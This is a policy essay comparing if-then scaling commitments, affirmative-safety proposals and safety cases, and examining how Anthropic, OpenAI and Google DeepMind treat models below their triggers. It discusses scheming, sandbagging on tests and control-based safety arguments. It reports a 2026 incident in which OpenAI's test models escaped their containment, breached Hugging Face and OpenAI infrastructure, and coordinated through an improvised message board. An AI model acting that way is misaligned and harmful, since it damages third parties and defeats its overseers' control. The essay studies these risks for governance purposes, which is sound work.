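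These are arguments for allowing scaling for now, so they answer the complaint that supporters simply assume scaling will continue. They don't show that scaling below the trigger is safe. They also depend on developers actually stopping at the trigger, because delaying a pause isn't worth it if the pause never comes.

There were grounds for doubt about voluntary policies from the start. METR's proposal included an exception that would, in some scenarios, let a company continue scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe. This honesty requirement is demanding, but a company could still go past the trigger without breaking its commitment.

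Critics also questioned whether Anthropic's first policy could ever force a pause. One called its security conditions a checklist the company could complete whenever it liked, and saw no realistic situation in which Anthropic would want to continue but couldn't. A defender replied that Anthropic had promised to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before the company had finished the checklist. They didn't resolve the disagreement, and one of them set up a prediction market on whether such a pause would happen.

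Greenblatt wrote in his later review that AI companies "probably won't actually pause unilaterally", so any hope for voluntary policies lay in building consensus or encouraging work on countermeasures. He added that he would not have fully disagreed with this in 2023. On *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a participant who mostly agreed that Anthropic's policy was toothless singled out its more subjective criteria, such as making a safety case about misalignment. Shah's proposal avoids much of this problem because a regulator would impose the pause, but it is therefore a defence of a law that did not exist rather than of the promises companies had made.

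### A floor for regulation

The defenders most plainly rejected the premise that governments would take a company's promise as a sign that the risk was under control. METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that outsiders would likely seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Christiano wanted the public to demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He believed a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold but still leave a lot of it, and he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not "responsible".

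Christiano said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He thought they made it easier, because they show regulators what companies can already do and help to legitimise the idea that serious precautions may be necessary. He acknowledged that he was no expert on policy, but said that people who knew more about it broadly agreed with him. Hubinger expected governments to be good at dealing with a minority of reckless companies once most of the industry had accepted a standard.

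Karnofsky made a more careful argument in *We're Not Ready* that the policies do more good than harm whether or not there is strong political support for rules well beyond what companies want. If there is, he expected lawmakers to treat the industry's standards as a minimum. If there isn't, he thought it a major benefit that those standards include conditional pauses, since the alternative is weaker. He also felt it would be wrong to fight an improvement because people might mistake it for enough. A critic replied that it would not be an improvement if people did make that mistake.

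Karnofsky doesn't discuss a case that falls between his two, in which lawmakers are willing to act but have no firm view of what to require. They might well adopt the industry's approach because it is ready and looks adequate, when they would have written something stricter without it. One critic feared this and predicted that governments might let companies scale until auditors could show clear signs of danger. The critic asked METR to say publicly that developers should provide affirmative evidence of safety, and that the absence of dangerous capabilities is not enough.

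METR's statement that its policies are no substitute for regulation only partly meets that request, because a law can be stricter than a company's promise and still let developers proceed when the evidence is unclear. Lawmakers could also find such a rule hard to correct because, as Karnofsky observed in his December 2024 article, every change to a law means a new political battle, whereas a company can revise its policy as often as it likes.

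## The affirmative-safety alternative: no scaling without a case that risk is low

By mid-2024, some critics had proposed an alternative to if-then commitments. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that a company developing or deploying a high-risk AI system should have to show a regulator that it keeps the risk below a limit the regulator has chosen. The company would have to give positive reasons for thinking that the risk is low, not just look for danger and find none. Wasil's co-authors include Simeon Campos and David Krueger, who had both criticised the case for scaling policies the year before.

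### What the developer must show

The regulator would first name the harms it wants to prevent and choose an acceptable probability for each. In the paper's illustration, the limits are 1 in 100,000 each for a major AI-enabled biological threat and for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. This list is much wider than Karnofsky's list of triggers, which he deliberately kept short.

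Wasil and colleagues stress that the figures are only examples. They don't say what period a limit covers, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year allows far more total risk than 1 in 100,000 over a company's lifetime. Their main model is nuclear power, where the US regulator limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans already face. An AI regulator would have no similarly familiar risk to compare with a loss of control.

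The developer would then submit technical evidence, starting with how the model behaves under varied and hostile testing. In one suggested experiment, a novice gives the feedback that trains a model for some task, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only how to tell the novice what they want to hear. Because a model might hide its aims, regulators could also ask for evidence about its internal workings. Testers might give the developer 100 models that behave identically in the test and ask it to identify the ones that have learned to disobey when nobody is watching. The best evidence would be a mathematical guarantee that the training process produces a safe model.

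Much of this evidence did not exist in 2024. By the paper's own account, research on models' inner workings had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and few formal guarantees existed for the most advanced systems.

Regulators would examine the company as well as its model. The company might have to show that no one could steal the model's weights and that it could respond to a sudden emergency, perhaps with a switch that lets the government halt a dangerous experiment. Inspectors could also assess the company's safety culture by watching the work, interviewing staff and reviewing past decisions, as International Atomic Energy Agency teams do at nuclear plants.

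Wasil and colleagues say little about what follows if the developer's case fails. They endorse the principle, from a voluntary US government framework, that a developer facing catastrophic risks should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them, and they want a regulator to apply it. A law would have to settle more, including what happens to a model the company has already trained. *Taking control*, which Wasil co-wrote, proposes intervening earlier, by prohibiting development that uses more than a certain amount of computing power until the developer has produced its evidence.

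### How a safety case works

The usual way to present such an argument is a safety case, which engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have used for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes its components. An objective defines "safe enough", for example a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An argument breaks this objective into smaller claims, evidence supports those claims, and the scope specifies which system and uses the conclusion covers. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

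*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the process of making a safety case into six steps. The developer describes everything it plans to deploy and where, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights. It then splits the system into smaller parts, argues that no part is likely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and argues the same about the parts acting together.

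They compare arguments that a model is safe to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be a baby, just as a model might be incapable of the harm (inability). He might be in jail, just as a model might be monitored and otherwise restricted (control). He might choose not to steal, just as a model might not cause harm even if it could (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm might vouch that the diamond is safe, just as a trusted AI adviser might one day vouch for another model (deference). They expect developers to begin with inability arguments and to need the others as models improve.

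Clymer and Krueger worked on both this paper and *Affirmative safety*, yet this paper's example of an acceptable risk is 0.1 percent over a deployment, a hundred times the 1 in 100,000 in *Affirmative safety*. Neither figure is a firm proposal, but people can evidently agree to require a safety case without agreeing on how safe a system has to be.

### A case for a model too weak to help a hacker

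*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. Suppose a company wants to sell access to a chatbot that writes simple programs but is poor at finding security flaws. The company begins its case by claiming that the chatbot poses no unacceptable cyber risk in this use. It then splits this into a claim about conventional attacks, which experts understand fairly well, and a claim about new kinds of attack that AI might make possible.

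For conventional attacks, the company looks at the easiest ways to do serious harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one scenario, a technical person with no security training uses the chatbot to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Since testing this on a real power grid would be unsafe, the company uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player hunts for a hidden string of characters in a practice system. It measures how well non-experts and apprentices do without the chatbot, then checks that non-experts using the chatbot don't reach the apprentices' level. It also tests the model working by itself, since a skilled attacker could build a more capable tool around it.

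Next the company has to argue that the model's low scores reflect its real ability. It tries many prompts, gives the model extra tools and trains it on worked solutions until more effort brings little improvement. Independent reviewers read the records. If the scores stay low, the company concludes that the model can't turn a novice into an apprentice, and it repeats the process for other kinds of attack.

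A developer with a cyber trigger in its if-then commitment would collect nearly all of this evidence. The safety case mostly adds the argument around it. Goemans and colleagues write out each assumption as a separate claim and list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. For instance, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, or a hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators. Some assumptions have no supporting evidence, such as the claim that careless testing and deliberate underperformance are the only reasons a test could understate a model's ability. A reviewer can at least see these weak points and ask about them.

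The template also covers dangers that nobody has listed, though less well. The company can't test for attacks nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for new ones after release, revise its case for any it finds, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come faster than the company can react, and that the company would have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all. This part of the case gives little reason to believe beforehand that the risk is low, because it is a plan for noticing harm once it has begun.

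Buhl and colleagues draw the clearest connection between safety cases and if-then commitments. A developer could build its safety case on the claim that its model crosses none of the triggers in its policy, but it would then have to justify the triggers and "argue that systems below the thresholds are safe enough to deploy", which an if-then commitment alone does not require.

For example, Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind a promise Anthropic had made to secure the weights of any model that could survive and copy itself on the internet. The argument is that a model is probably safe if it can't copy itself, or if the company both secures its weights and monitors what it does. Written out, the argument is obviously flawed, because a model that can't copy itself might still help someone make a weapon.

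Someone must also be able to reject the safety case. In nuclear power and the offshore oil industry, a regulator must approve it before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues also describe safety cases that companies use internally, with senior managers making the decision. An internal safety case may be just as good, but the company is then judging itself, much as it does under a voluntary if-then commitment.

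Most of this work is about deploying a model, whereas critics of if-then commitments object just as much to training the next one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the AI literature for this narrow focus. In ordinary safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They complain that AI safety cases present a model as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". This is very close to Wasil's original complaint, which safety cases were supposed to address.

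### Whether the rule would be a ban

Soon after Wasil first argued for putting the burden of proof on developers, a reader replied that enforcing the rule literally would ban AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The reader expected a government unwilling to impose a ban to end up with something worse. It might demand a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to write, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never uses a racial slur. Even *Taking control* concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

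Supporters can answer that they want strong evidence rather than proof, and that a developer can supply it for a weak model. Clymer and colleagues think tests of dangerous capabilities are usable now and can support a strong case when a model is far from dangerous. Their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that could barely write coherent paragraphs. In a later discussion, a supporter of safety cases thought it would be pretty easy to make one for GPT-4 and impossible for true AGI without real advances in alignment, and wrote that this was the point.

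The rule would not stop all AI development, but it might well stop the most advanced work, and many of its supporters would be glad if it did. How strong this objection is depends on how dangerous the models are. Someone who thinks the most advanced work has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone will accept a long halt, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will consider the halt an enormous waste.

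Showing that risk is low is harder if the regulator insists on numbers. Suppose a developer could run independent tests that each had the same chance of exposing the failure it feared. It would need about 300,000 in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. Catastrophes are much harder to sample than failures in this example. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative objective in their template because they think nobody can reliably check an AI system against a numerical risk limit at present, and that a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can deliver. A reviewer would therefore have to pass GPT-2 on judgement. If the regulator accepts that, it must decide how capable a model can be before judgement is no longer enough.

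### Drug regulators, rivals and paperwork

The objection to Wasil's comparison with the FDA was that officials who can refuse a product may refuse too many good ones. Critics have complained that the agency took longer than its British counterpart to approve a Covid vaccine, but also that it approves drugs too readily, including a recent one for Alzheimer's disease. One reply was that an AI regulator could copy the agency's structure without its officials' poor judgement. But the structure may be part of the problem, since people can see the victims of a bad approval more easily than the victims of a delay.

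A better reply is that the regulator can weigh benefits when deciding how much risk to accept, as Goemans and colleagues assume it will. British safety law also requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop adding precautions when their burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they removed. This would help the developer of a useful model with modest risks, but it would help much less if the risk were human extinction, because hardly any precaution would then look disproportionate.

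Strict rules could also stop a responsible company from being the first to build AGI and let a less responsible one win. This is a serious problem if a single company adopts the rule voluntarily. A law would bind that company's domestic rivals too, though not its foreign ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments set limits and developers show that they meet them, and suggests that companies might compete to write better safety cases. This could happen if a good case is within reach, but otherwise companies have more to gain by moving to a country without the rule.

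A weak safety case can also become mere paperwork. Clymer and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and afterwards wanted "risk cases" that would make people look for possible failures. They also cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a safety case may leave out an important danger without the reviewer noticing. They recommend that independent experts write a case against each AI system, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. The idea could still work for AI, but existing practice offers little support for it.

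In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of researchers' views, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Other industries have also used safety cases mainly to address accidents. A safety case for an AI system has to hold up against people trying to misuse the system, and perhaps against a model trying to deceive its testers, and engineers have much less experience writing safety cases of that kind.

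The reviewers would need considerable expertise, too. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates approval regulation, which requires developers to get permission before proceeding, but lists seven measures needed for it to work for the most advanced models. An unprepared regulator might refuse everything or, under political pressure, find reasons to approve everything. One sceptic thought safety cases especially vulnerable to such pressure, because a law that requires "an adequate case" lets the regulator decide what is adequate. Outsiders can more easily check a trigger with a specified test.

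### Can developers make strong cases in time?

Research since the start of 2025 suggests that developers can make reasonable safety cases for some models, but probably not for the ones that matter most. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that if a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, there is less than a 20 percent chance that companies will produce a thorough argument that the risk to humanity's future is very low (about 0.25 percent over a company's lifetime).

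Such a company would need security that could keep out hackers working for the most capable states, and it would have to deal with scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks that even if all the evidence came out unusually well, he might still put the chance of scheming at about 3 percent. The company would then need further safeguards that cut the risk more than tenfold. He also notes that there could be an 80 percent chance that everything is fine, yet no one might be able to tell whether it is. A high probability of safety is therefore not enough for a safety case, which needs evidence that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones.

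Here too, Greenblatt doubts that a company would pause alone. In many situations he wouldn't want a notably responsible company to do so, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. He thinks making a case for a 5 percent risk is more feasible, though still difficult. That is 5,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and his co-authors gave as an example limit on the risk of losing control of AI.

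Joshua Clymer is more hopeful in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. He thinks companies could already give high assurance against some misuse, because Anthropic's safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of attack by fairly skilled contractors. For AI far beyond human ability, he doesn't expect high assurance for at least five years. He does think developers could become more than 90 percent confident that such a system was safe, by having each trusted model help check a slightly more capable successor. But that still leaves up to a 10 percent chance of being wrong, far above any limit in the papers he co-wrote.

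Clymer co-wrote the affirmative-safety proposal, but he now thinks companies should first be asked to publish reports of the risks they observe. He considers safety cases less politically viable in the near term because they take more work and would restrict AI development much more.

Inability arguments are becoming weaker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a safety case that originally relied on Google DeepMind's inability arguments, and lists challenges to it. For example, a model might use strategies no human would think of, or tools and memory might make it stealthier in use than in testing. Many of these challenges would defeat an argument from inability alone, but they weaken the new version less, since it relies mainly on control measures. According to the paper, there is a strong case for removing the inability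 argument altogether.

### Three designs compared

A regulator could rely on triggers alone, require a safety case for every model, or use triggers to set how demanding each case must be.

| Design | What the developer must show for an apparently weak model | If the evidence is unclear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers alone | Tests have not found a trigger capability | Depends on the wording, and work may continue | Nobody has to examine dangers without a trigger |
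| A safety case for every model | The risk is acceptably low | Work waits | Heavy costs for models that few people fear |
| Triggers that set the demands of the case | A short case, including why the model belongs in the lowest tier | The developer makes the more demanding case or waits | Disputes over where the tiers begin |

Few people want a full safety case for every model. Wasil and colleagues limit their proposal to advanced, high-risk systems, and Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for the highest-risk ones. Someone must therefore decide which models are risky enough to need a safety case. That decision works like a trigger, because a model that falls outside the requirement can go ahead without any argument for its safety.

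Graduated requirements have a precedent in safety engineering, where engineers assess how dangerous a failure would be and then set a "safety integrity level" that the protection must reach. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, although they note long-standing reservations about safety integrity levels. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies a similar idea to a hypothetical single AGI project, whose technical teams would have to make a safety case to the board before passing each threshold in a series.

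Under this arrangement, the developer of a weak model can write a short case based on easy tests, which addresses Karnofsky's concern about imposing heavy burdens where the danger is small. Every model within the scheme has a safety argument that a reviewer can reject, so nobody can treat the absence of a trigger as permission. The developer must also explain why the triggers are in the right place.

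The scheme could still end up allowing scaling by default. If a model goes into the lowest tier whenever tests find nothing alarming, a model with a dangerous capability that the tests missed would get an easy review. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to show, with a margin for error, that the model lacks the capabilities of the next tier. It could also assign tiers by the computing power used in training, as *Taking control* proposes. Anyone can calculate that before training begins, without first finding a danger, but it is a crude guide to what a model can do.

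Graduated requirements would not resolve disagreement about the danger, because people would still disagree about where the tiers should begin. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in the next generation of models will want a demanding safety case now, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will want a short one. The tiers would make the disagreement less stark, though, because a model just below a boundary would still need some evidence that it is safe.

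The dispute will probably be fiercest over which models belong in the top tier. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for strict adherence to affirmative safety but concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before anyone trains them. A project that took both statements seriously would have to stop before the top tier, so a developer that wanted to continue would have a strong incentive to argue that its next model belonged one tier lower.

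## What company policies require below the trigger, and what risk remains there

Much of the argument about implicit permission took place in 2023, when few companies had a policy to examine. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later covered twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Readers can check the wording of such policies to see whether a company takes no position on models below the trigger, tolerates them, or declares them acceptable. Companies differ on this, and OpenAI has changed its wording with each new framework.

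### From limits on risk to lists of capabilities

The promise with the most signatories is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which leading AI companies accepted in May 2024 and others had joined by February 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless reduced, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

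The Seoul commitments use thresholds of risk, whereas the trigger in Karnofsky's example was a capability. A company that promises to keep risk below a limit needs some idea of how risky each model is, including any danger for which nobody has written a trigger. In this respect the commitments are closer to affirmative safety than most current company policies. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has kept to them. A company that calls one level of risk intolerable also implies that it will tolerate anything lower.

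Companies' own frameworks mostly rely on lists of capabilities. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then set each trigger at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Developers can test for a capability much more easily than they can measure a risk. But as Campos complained, this approach provides no trigger for a danger nobody foresaw.

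### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and version 2.2 in May 2025, then replaced version 2.2 in February 2026. Under these versions, a model that reached certain capability thresholds needed the stronger security or deployment safeguards of ASL-3. A model that didn't could stay under the safeguards of ASL-2, the tier below. The policy therefore implicitly allowed Anthropic to keep developing and selling that model with the protections it already had. Anthropic itself determined whether a model had reached a threshold, and it recorded its tests in an internal document called a Capability Report.

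The main duty below the trigger was to keep testing, and Anthropic did this imperfectly. In the policy's public change history, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found when it reviewed the first year. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the promised sixfold safety buffer, because it couldn't predict capabilities that far ahead with confidence.

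Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and the three-day one hardly matters. The other two are more worrying, because tests are most of the protection for a model below the trigger. Anthropic began tracking the gaps in its methods, and in version 2.0 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also lets a model go longer without one.

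In March 2025, version 2.1 added a trigger for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split the trigger for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, which changed nothing for models below ASL-3.

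Anthropic sometimes did more than its triggers required. Its policy called for an affirmative case about misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) only after a model reached the lower of the two research levels. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because the level was becoming harder to rule out. It had promised such reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise was separate from the policy's triggers, so a company could follow the same policy fully without making it.

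### OpenAI's changing wording

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models' risk from low to critical and stated that only those scoring "medium" or below after safeguards "can be deployed". Strictly, this only restricted deployment, and OpenAI could have held back a medium model without breaking the rule. But anyone checking whether a medium model could be released would have concluded that it could.

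OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), explaining that they had played no practical part in the work. That left two triggers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by enabling novices to make known biological threats. A Critical model could create an unprecedented danger.

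Before OpenAI deploys a model covered by the framework, it runs a set of automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders. If the scores are below levels chosen in advance, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and "recommend no further action". It can also ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group and makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

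This procedure fits the tolerance interpretation because OpenAI can proceed with the model without showing that it is safe overall. But elsewhere in the same framework, the company came close to certification when it wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It also wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

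That assurance covered only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI leaves smaller harms to its other safety work. It also removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that the risk did not fit this definition. Google DeepMind has a trigger for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. The same model's persuasive ability could therefore reach a trigger at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

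OpenAI's two triggers, High and Critical, also restrict different things. A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. Safeguards must reduce the risk of severe harm during development only if the model reaches Critical. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Critical is therefore the trigger that matters most for scaling, and a model can be very dangerous without reaching it.

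In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet new legal requirements. It covers a lower level of harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement. If the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for safety, the model "may be deployed". OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having passed a trigger without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out.

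This permission depends on an argument for safety. Critics could fairly call that an improvement on a rule that depends only on test results. OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it gives no number for that level.

The companion framework also gives some idea of how much help a model can provide below the trigger. OpenAI's lowest cyber tier, which is below the equivalent of High, includes models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods. Its examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A model in the lowest biology tier may lower barriers for experts or provide step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. OpenAI treats these models as posing some risk, but it doesn't expect their help to add enough danger to reach its trigger.

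### Google DeepMind's presumption of acceptability

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, a model found to have reached no trigger is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". The company's reason is that such a model should not have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in the framework.

The rule covers further development, so it permits scaling as well as release. It also treats a negative finding as evidence that the capability is absent, which the critics object to.

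To avoid missing a capability, Google DeepMind tries to give a model the tools and computing power that users are likely to give it. It also sets alert thresholds below its main triggers, so that staff look more closely if a model might reach a main trigger before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 added a lower set of triggers, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some harms that would be significant but not severe. One applies when a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so doubt about the model activates the safeguards. The company has no equivalent lower trigger for cyberattacks or manipulation.

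Google DeepMind makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. If a model sets off an alert but staff judge that it is still far from the trigger, they may change the alert level. This doesn't change the trigger, but it means the company's own judgement partly determines how much warning the buffer gives.

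Google DeepMind assigns the decision to accept a model's remaining risk to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the new lower triggers but calls the governance section thin and objects that the company relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Companies can still apply safeguards where they consider the risk "acceptable." When it published the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safety and security measures before models reach its triggers, as part of ordinary development. It also keeps the option to impose stricter measures for other reasons.

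| Policy | What the company must do below the trigger | Who decides that a model is below it | Whether the model may proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Keep risk under the limits it has set for itself | The company | Only if the company assesses the remaining risk as below its limits |
| Anthropic, versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Test at regular intervals and keep the safeguards of the current tier | Anthropic, using an internal report | Yes, by implication |
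| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Run automated tests, and prepare safeguards if the model seems likely to reach a trigger | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice; the board can reverse it | Advisers may "recommend no further action" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Record why the risk is acceptable | OpenAI, with internal and sometimes outside advice | It "may be deployed" if the remaining risk is acceptable |
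| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Test before first release, and again after major changes | Google DeepMind, through internal bodies it does not name | Yes, the company deems the risk acceptable |

In every row, the company decides whether its own model is below the trigger. Google DeepMind's policy explicitly permits models below it, OpenAI's and the Seoul commitments permit them conditionally, and Anthropic's permits them by implication. The critics are therefore largely right that these policies license such models, although "implicitly" is too weak for Google DeepMind's. The critics are less accurate in claiming that the policies require only tests, since companies keep some ordinary safeguards and OpenAI now has to justify its decision.

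None of the policies requires a company to proceed when a model is below the trigger. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its new policy that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But this freedom makes a model safer only if the company notices a danger and chooses to act.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out how good they were at hacking. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got around the controls separating them from other systems and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

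According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at another service.

The security tool monitored the network, but OpenAI was not monitoring the model itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its largest training runs and the internal use of its most advanced models. It was applying safeguards in proportion to expected danger, as defenders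 of if-then commitments recommend, but it misjudged the danger.

The models in the breach may have reached at least one cyber trigger. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High on cyber. But they had not reached Critical, the trigger for the strictest safeguards during development. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced its first Critical designation, given in September to a model called Astra. Astra had no part in the breach.

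OpenAI had foreseen something like this, warning in its 2025 framework that a High cyber model able to act alone for long periods might bypass the systems that contain and monitor it, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misalignment for High models in "large-scale internal deployment", but a safety test might not count as such a deployment. Developers test a model to learn whether it has reached a trigger. Here the test caused the harm, and a rule that takes effect only after the results come in can't prevent that.

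OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and began monitoring all training of that kind, and all tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

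Sol had been rated High, not Critical, so OpenAI was now putting stricter safeguards on the development of models that had not reached its development trigger. This supports the defenders' point that a company can go beyond its written commitments. But OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A company has a commercial reason to avoid that increase before an accident, and OpenAI extended its monitoring only after one.

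In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), whether or not the model had reached a trigger. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage, starting with isolating models during research.

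The breach was serious but fell far short of a catastrophe by OpenAI's definition. It is good evidence that a capable company can misjudge a model and misread a warning, though much weaker evidence about how likely such a mistake is to kill thousands of people.

### How small risks add up

The policies mostly deal with one model at a time, which can hide the total risk from a series of acceptable decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that thirty models are released below the trigger and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent.

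Thirty releases is not many. If each of the twelve companies in METR's comparison released three models, there would be 36. The total is far more sensitive to the risk of each release, which nobody has measured:

| Illustrative risk per release | Chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty releases |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 26 percent |

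The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Companies use similar methods and tests, so their models may share the same flaws. The total risk could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if a shared flaw meant that either all thirty models caused a catastrophe or none did, to 3 percent, if no two could ever fail together. Assuming independence puts the estimate near the top of that range.

A bigger problem is that the risk is unlikely to stay the same from one release to the next. Later models are more capable, which may make them more dangerous, though developers may also learn from earlier releases. The calculation doesn't show which effect is stronger, but it does show why a limit such as 0.1 percent per deployment, the example in *Safety Cases*, could be reasonable for a single model and too high for an industry. To keep the total risk across thirty such releases to 0.1 percent, a regulator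 would need to limit each one to about 1 in 30,000.

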